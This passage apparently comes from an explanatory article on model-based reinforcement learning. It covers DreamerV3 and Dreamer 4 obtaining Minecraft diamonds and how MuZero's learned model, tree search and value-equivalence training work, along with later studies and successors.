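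Accounts of how long DreamerV3 played also differ. The revision and the *Nature* paper both equate 100 million steps with "about 100 days" of game time, but at 20 steps a second, that many steps take 58 days. Hafner and colleagues' other figures fit the rate of 20 steps a second. On the project page for *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, they put the first diamond at 30 million steps, or 17 days. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* reports "nine days of continuous play", which matches the training time on the processor. DreamerV3 could fit 58 days of play into nine because it played 64 copies of the game at once.

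### How the result changed between versions

In the January 2023 preprint, only 24 of 40 runs found a diamond. Those runs found diamonds in 50 episodes out of at least 111,000 across all runs, and the best run did so in six. All 10 runs of the revised agent later found one. This is unlikely to be luck, since 10 runs with a 60% chance of success each would all succeed only 0.6% of the time. The revised agent trained on each recorded Minecraft step 32 times instead of 16, but so much else had changed that it's hard to tell what caused the improvement.

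The earlier Minecraft result is arguably the better evidence that DreamerV3 works on a new task without tuning. Hafner and colleagues had chosen that version's hyperparameters on Atari and robot control, then used them unchanged in Minecraft. Hafner told *Scientific American* that "we built this whole algorithm without that in mind". They had seen those Minecraft results when they revised the algorithm, although they again used its default settings. The preprint and revision call DreamerV3 the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human data or a curriculum, and the *Nature* paper qualifies this claim with "to our knowledge".

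### How much did the easier conditions help?

DreamerV3's success may owe much to the set-up. The 12 rewards mark the route to the diamond, so the agent never has to discover by itself that a crafting table is useful. One-step crafting and fast block breaking remove much of the physical difficulty. OpenAI's earlier agent, VPT (Video PreTraining), had neither one-step crafting nor fast block breaking. It learned first from human play and then by RL, and needed 720 graphics processors for nine days. Hafner and colleagues report that it obtained diamonds in 2.5% of episodes.

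DreamerV3 didn't learn the ordinary game from scratch. Hafner and colleagues calculated that an untrained agent couldn't break a block at the game's normal block-breaking speed. But the three baselines had the same rewards and controls, and their best runs got only as far as the iron pickaxe. The easier conditions alone were therefore not enough to get a diamond, at least within 100 million steps.

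The baselines' failure is weaker evidence that the world model made the difference, because Hafner and colleagues gave every agent the same amount of play, not the same amount of computation. They note that their PPO runs about 10 times faster than DreamerV3 because it reuses less data, so PPO might have gone further with more play. They did tune IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft, which makes the comparison fairer. They didn't report DreamerV3's results without the intermediate rewards or the fast block breaking, so we can't tell from these experiments how much each aid contributed.

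### Dreamer 4: learning without playing

DreamerV3 learned by playing badly for a long time, which would be expensive or dangerous with a real robot. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, set themselves a different problem, to obtain a diamond by learning only from recordings. Their agent, Dreamer 4, had 2,541 hours of human play from VPT's dataset, with the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and never practised in the real game. It replaces the RSSM with two larger networks and trains in stages:

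1. A tokenizer learns to compress each video frame into a set of vectors. Training hides up to 90% of a frame's patches, and the tokenizer has to reconstruct the whole frame.
2. A dynamics model learns to generate the next frame's vectors from recent frames and actions. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and has 1.6 billion parameters.
3. The model gains outputs for actions and rewards. The policy learns to imitate people on 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, and the reward output learns to recognise when a task is complete.
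4. The policy practises in sequences generated by the model, each starting from a recorded moment. A critic estimates later rewards, as in earlier Dreamers. A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitated behaviour, which probably also limits model exploitation.

The dynamics model generates a frame by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, like many image generators. With 64 steps per frame, an early version produced 0.8 frames a second, far below the game's 20. Cutting this to four steps increased the speed to 9.1 frames a second but also raised a standard measure of video error from 306 to 875. Hafner and colleagues recovered most of the quality with "shortcut" training, in which the network learns to take one large step to the point it would reach in two smaller ones.

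Hafner and colleagues also dealt with compounding error. Many such generators predict the direction from the noise to the clean data, which they suspect leaves small flaws that build up over a long video. They instead had their model predict the clean vectors and measured the loss on them, which reduced the error from 329 to 151. With further changes, the final model had an error of 57 and ran at 21 frames a second on one graphics processor. Training used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's AI chips.

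Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in 7 of 1,000 test episodes. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained three of the items:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, imitation only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from Google's Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
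| Dreamer 4, with imagination training | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Seven diamonds is a small number, so the success rate for getting an iron pickaxe is a better measure of what the world model contributed. Starting from the world model raised this rate from 0.6% to 16.9% before any training inside the model, which means that learning to predict video had already produced useful features. Training inside the model then raised the rate to 29.0% and cut the average time to get the pickaxe from 17.0 minutes to 13.3.

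Dreamer 4 also had help with planning, because during the tests it followed a hand-written list of tasks that began with 10 logs and 20 planks and ended with diamonds. Without such a list, the imitation agent that started from the world model got an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of episodes. VPT had no list either, so comparing its zeros with Dreamer 4's results overstates Dreamer 4's advantage. For a direct comparison, Hafner and colleagues trained an imitation agent from scratch without task inputs, and it got a stone pickaxe in 8.8% of episodes but never an iron one.

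DreamerV3's 0.4% and Dreamer 4's 0.7% may look like successive scores on one test, but almost everything about the two tests differed:

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | About 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of human play |
| Observations | 64-by-64 images, inventory and health data | 640-by-360 images only |
| Controls | 25 actions, with one-step crafting and fast block breaking | Mouse and keyboard, with crafting through the game's menus |
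| Guidance | Rewards for 12 items during training | Labelled tasks in training, and an ordered list of them in the test |
| Episode length | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |

### Playing inside Dreamer 4's model

Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model without the agent, by having a person play inside it. The player attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall, riding a boat and using a furnace, while the model generated every frame. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis and none in Lucid, both earlier Minecraft models. Oasis tended to add large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks.

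Dreamer 4's world model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play. That is about six times as long as in earlier models, but very short for a game in which a player may need to find the way back to a cave. The items it shows in the inventory are also sometimes unclear or change over time. An agent could therefore use the model to practise placing a block accurately, but not to practise keeping track of its supplies over a 20-minute search.

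The model needed few recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but supplied the players' actions for only 100 hours. On two measures of how closely the generated frames matched the real ones, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from having all the actions. When they gave it actions only from the game's ordinary landscapes, it still achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement in two very different-looking regions that it had seen only in video without actions. This matters because online video is plentiful but almost never comes with a record of the actions.

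### Reproductions and later Minecraft agents

Other developers have begun to rebuild Dreamer 4. Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026) describes an open version by Diego Martì Monso, Francesco Sacco and Edward Hu, released in July 2026 with code for training the tokenizer and the dynamics model. That release didn't include the imitation and imagination training that turns the model into an agent. *Dreamer-MC*, another open reproduction of the world model, provides only the code for running it. So neither release tests the diamond result.

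Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes Pan, a Minecraft agent with 4 billion parameters that extends the idea of learning from video without actions. Pan first trains on internet video, treating a later frame as the goal of the frames before it. It learns to predict how likely a goal is to be reached and what the next frame would look like if the player were pursuing it, whereas Dreamer 4's model predicts what would follow from a particular action. Pan then learns which buttons to press from a smaller dataset that includes actions.

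## MuZero: a model that predicts only reward, value and policy

Dreamer's models learn mostly by reconstructing what the agent observes. MuZero instead trains its model to predict only the quantities its planner uses. DeepMind developed it from its earlier program AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. AlphaZero used a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and it looked ahead using a simulator of the game's rules.

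*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways AlphaZero's search used the rules: to work out the position after a move, to exclude illegal moves, and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero uses a learned model for all three.

MuZero still gets some help from the rules. The game environment supplies the legal moves in the current position, so the search considers only those for its first step. Deeper in the search, MuZero has no such list, but the network soon learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its training games. The environment also determines when a real game ends and who won. The input format uses some knowledge of chess too. MuZero receives the last 100 positions so that it can predict draws correctly, and each move specifies any piece a pawn promotes to. The abstract's phrase "without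 any knowledge of the game rules" is therefore a fair description of how MuZero looks ahead, but slightly overstated for the whole system.

### The three functions

MuZero's model consists of three networks, where k counts imagined steps from the present:

- Representation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
- Dynamics: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
- Prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns recent observations into a latent state. Its input is the last 32 frames and actions in Atari, and the last eight positions in Go. Given a latent state and a proposed action, the function g deterministically returns the expected reward and the next latent state. From any latent state, the function f estimates the value v and a policy p, which gives each action a probability.

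In Atari, MuZero's latent state is a 6-by-6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, or 9,216 in all. In Go it has 92,416 numbers, for a board with 361 points. MuZero saves effort because the state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen or the board, not because it is especially small.

### One simulation of the search

Atari has up to 18 actions, so there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of just five. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores only a few of them. It grows a tree in which each node is a latent state and each branch is an action. For every branch it stores the number of visits N, the average return Q from those visits, and the prior P, which is the probability that f gave the action. One simulation has three stages:

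1. Selection: starting from the present state, follow the branch with the highest score at each node until reaching a branch the search hasn't tried.
2. Expansion: use g to compute the reward and latent state at the end of that branch, and f to compute the new state's policy and value. Add the state to the tree.
3. Backup: for each branch on the path, add up the discounted rewards from there to the new state, plus the discounted value of the new state. Include this return in the branch's average Q and add one to its visits.

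The score in the selection stage is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where N(s) is the total number of visits to all the actions at that node. The factor c grows very slowly with N(s), from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800 visits. Suppose a node has two actions and 16 visits. Action A has a Q of 0.6, a prior of 0.6 and 12 visits, so it scores 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83. Action B has a Q of 0.5, a prior of 0.4 and 4 visits, so it scores 0.5 + 0.40 = 0.90. The search tries B next, although A looks better so far. As B's visits increase, its bonus shrinks, and the search returns to A unless B's average improves. Atari returns can be any size, so MuZero first rescales Q to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree.

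MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 per decision in Atari, then samples an action based on how often the simulations visited each one. Early in training, an action's probability equals its share of the visits, so an action with 400 of 800 visits has a probability of 0.5. Later in Atari training, the sampling increasingly favours the most visited action. Each simulation uses the dynamics function g at most once, so an Atari decision takes no more than 50 predicted steps, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet.

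### Training over five steps

To train the model, MuZero picks a moment t from a stored game, encodes the observations up to that point with h, and applies g five times with the actions it actually took. The loss is

L = Σₖ₌₀⁵ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + β‖θ‖²

The three terms in brackets measure the errors in reward, value and policy, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The reward term starts at k = 1 because no action leads to the first state. The reward target u is the real reward. The policy target π is the share of visits each action received in MuZero's search at that time step. The search usually chooses better actions than the policy network alone, so training the network to match the search improves it, and the improved network then guides later searches better.

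The value target z combines n real rewards with ν, the value that the search estimated n steps later:

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

If the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 2, the discount is 0.9 and the search value after them is 10, the value target is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 10 = 9.91. In Atari, MuZero uses 10 real rewards. In board games, the target is instead the final result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

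MuZero's loss has no term that compares the predicted latent state with the one the representation function h would compute from the observation that actually followed. So the networks can represent the future in any way that gives the right rewards, values and policies.

### Value equivalence

This idea came from the predictron, a DeepMind model that predicted future reward but didn't choose actions. In *The Predictron*, Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016) argued that a model for planning in a game needs to predict the score but not the shapes and colours of enemies. One step of such a model could represent travelling to the end of a corridor. They trained the predictron on random mazes and simulated pool, where it predicted more accurately than ordinary deep networks.

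The MuZero paper calls such models value equivalent: from the same starting point, they give the same total reward as the real environment. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the definition precise. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, they calculate

Tπv(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γv(s′) ],

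the expected reward for one step plus the discounted number assigned to the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same answer for every combination. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) restricts the functions to the true values of the chosen policies, which Rawat considers the closest match to MuZero's training.

Suppose a door leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and each room has a value of 10. A model that always predicts the red room gives the correct average, 10, so its mistake is harmless. If a new task makes the red room worth 20 and the blue room worth 0, the correct average is still 10, but the model gives 20. Requiring a model to be correct for more policies and functions rules out more models, until only a perfect model of the environment remains. With 100 states and four actions, it takes 100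 independent functions and four independent policies to guarantee this.

Grimm and colleagues also tested value equivalence in practice, using limited-capacity models on small tasks, including cart-pole and a game of catching a falling object. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when capacity was very limited.

### What discarding detail gains and costs

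An agent may do better if its model discards detail that doesn't affect reward. In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) placed simulated robots in front of 2,500 different grids of coloured squares. The agent's last action and the elapsed time determined which grid appeared, so a model could learn to predict the background perfectly, though this didn't help with the task. DreamerV3 reproduced the background accurately but not the robot's body. DrQ-v2, a model-free agent whose image encoder learns from reward, performed much better. The experiment is direct evidence of a weakness in reconstruction, but it supports MuZero's approach only indirectly because Hutson and colleagues didn't test MuZero.

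Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *StarWM*, found a similar problem with an object that jumped to a random position at every step. DreamerV3 encoded the position almost perfectly, although it was useless for prediction, and lost track of the object's shape over 15 imagined steps. Their model learns which parts of the image respond to actions or change predictably, and reconstructs mainly those. They chose this compromise because a model without reconstruction may discard something that matters.

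Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, measured how much MuZero loses by predicting only reward, value and policy. On unfamiliar levels of 16 video games, MuZero scored 0.50 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.36 for a similar model-free agent. Adding image reconstruction raised MuZero's score to 0.57, and training it to predict its own future latent states raised it to 0.64. In the game Chaser, plain MuZero's latent state contained the character's exact current position, but its predicted latent state five steps ahead no longer contained the exact position. Predicting reward and value alone apparently did not teach the model everything useful even for the task it trained on.

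New tasks are even harder for MuZero. Anand and colleagues trained it on 10 robot-arm tasks, where it succeeded 97.6% of the time, but it succeeded only 26.5% of the time on new tasks without further training. Adding reconstruction didn't help here (25.0%), so missing visual detail can't be the whole explanation. The agent also had to discover what the new tasks rewarded, and its experience came from behaviour suited to the old ones.

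### The 2019 results

After a million training updates, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It used a smaller network than AlphaZero to evaluate each position. For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 16 to train the network.

They also trained a separate agent for each of 57 Atari games. The table compares MuZero with the strongest earlier agents, both model-free (human = 100%):

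| Agent | Frames per game | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% |

Twenty billion frames is over 10 years of continuous play. The Reanalyze version needs much less because it reruns the search on old games with the latest network, which gives it better targets without new play. These fresh searches supply the policy target in 80% of updates. DreamerV3 has since beaten Reanalyze's median score with the same number of frames.

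The median does not show that MuZero scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, where rewards are rare and hard to reach. Sparse rewards may be a particular problem for a model that learns from reward and value, since it has very little to learn from if the agent never finds a reward.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the length of the search after training. In Go, MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds. When given up to 10 seconds per move, it still matched AlphaZero, which searched using the true rules. In Atari, scores rose only until about 100 simulations, then levelled off and fell slightly. The researchers suggest this was because the Atari model was less accurate. Another possible reason is that the policy network had already learned most of what search could add, since MuZero played well even with a single simulation.

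### Testing the learned model

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents on cart-pole, 30 on a lunar-landing task and 20 on the Atari game *Breakout*. They gave each agent's model a sequence of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the real total. The errors were close to zero for one or two steps but grew with longer sequences, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy.

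The errors were larger for action sequences the agent was less likely to take, as He and colleagues found by checking every possible sequence of eight actions in cart-pole and four in the other tasks. In cart-pole and lunar landing, models from early in training also gave inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits how much planning can improve a policy, because planning with an inaccurate model may miss a better one.

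He and colleagues then removed the policy prior from the search by giving every action the same probability. This search worked to some extent in cart-pole but failed completely in the other two tasks. With the prior restored, planning beat the policy network alone in cart-pole and lunar landing, but not in *Breakout*. The prior favours actions like those in the training data, so it steers the search towards sequences that the model predicts more accurately. In a cart-pole test early in training, the search had smaller prediction errors with the prior than without it.

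To isolate the model, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's value estimates with random sequences of imagined actions. The planning horizon for lunar landing was 128 steps, although the model had trained on only 10 at a time. This was a severe test because the normal agent never relies on its model in this way.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's latent states by adding a decoder that turns them back into images. They trained models on 9-by-9 Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, and the Atari games *Breakout*, *Ms. Pacman* and *Pong*. The decoder's loss also shaped the latent states, so these models may contain more visual detail than the original MuZero. Adding the decoder had little overall effect on playing strength. For example, the Go rating rose from 1,000 to 1,089, while the average *Breakout* score fell from 383 to 359.

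In the two board games, the decoded positions stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but were blurry after 20. The Atari images were worse. The decoder couldn't show the ball in *Breakout* even without looking ahead, and moving objects in *Ms. Pacman* were unclear. In Gomoku, the search sometimes placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after a player had won. These impossible positions did little harm because the value estimates stayed accurate for about 10 moves past the end of the game.

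Guei and colleagues also found that averaging can cancel errors. If the true value is 0.5 and four estimates are 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, every estimate is wrong but their average is right. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 imagined steps had much smaller errors than single estimates. MCTS benefits because it chooses by the average return of each branch. Averaging can't remove errors that are always too high or always too low. It also made no significant difference in *Pong*, where the errors were stable and limited in size.

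More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in *Pong*, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In *Breakout* and *Ms. Pacman*, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

### Why an inaccurate model can still win at Go

These errors are compatible with MuZero's success in long Go searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the policy prior and the value estimates, both of which He and colleagues removed in their hardest test. The prior makes a longer search spend much of its extra time on plausible moves, where the model is more likely to be accurate. The search also only has to rank the moves correctly, which it can do even if the model represents the board imprecisely.

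Go is also a favourable case. Its rules involve no chance, the whole position is visible, and every stone can affect the result, so there is little irrelevant detail to discard. Guei and colleagues found that errors generally grew more slowly in board games than in Atari, but they used small networks and a 9-by-9 board. He and colleagues tested no board games. The Go model might still fail in a search without the prior. MuZero's results show that the model works well with the rest of the agent, but not that it has learned the rules for every possible position.

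### Successors

In addition to predicting reward, value and policy, EfficientZero trains each predicted latent state to match the one computed from the real observation that followed. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that it was the first agent to beat average human performance on Atari after only two hours of play per game. It scored close to DQN, an early model-free agent, while using 500 times less data. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extends the method to continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies to a joint. It needs half as many simulations as Sampled MuZero, an earlier version of MuZero that searches over a sample of the possible actions.

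Rawat explains that Stochastic MuZero handles games of chance by adding an "afterstate" between the agent's action and the next state, like the moment between moving a piece and the next roll of the dice. But according to Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, MuZero's loss can favour a model that leaves out randomness over a correct random model. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. A correct random model draws 0 or 10 independently of the actual outcome, so its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts 5 has an error of only 25, so training favours it. Voelcker and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the model's own variance. They also prove that a model without randomness can be enough to predict average values one step ahead, which supports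 MuZero's original design. In some environments, however, they found that random models did better.

Outside games, researchers have applied MuZero to video compression and computer memory (both cited by Guei and colleagues). In video compression, it handles rate control, which means choosing how much data to use for each part of a video. COMET, the agent in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), replaces MuZero's single latent state with a set of "slots" for separate objects and searches over those. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) looks for mathematical guarantees for MuZero-style learning in much simpler systems with linear dynamics and bell-curve noise.
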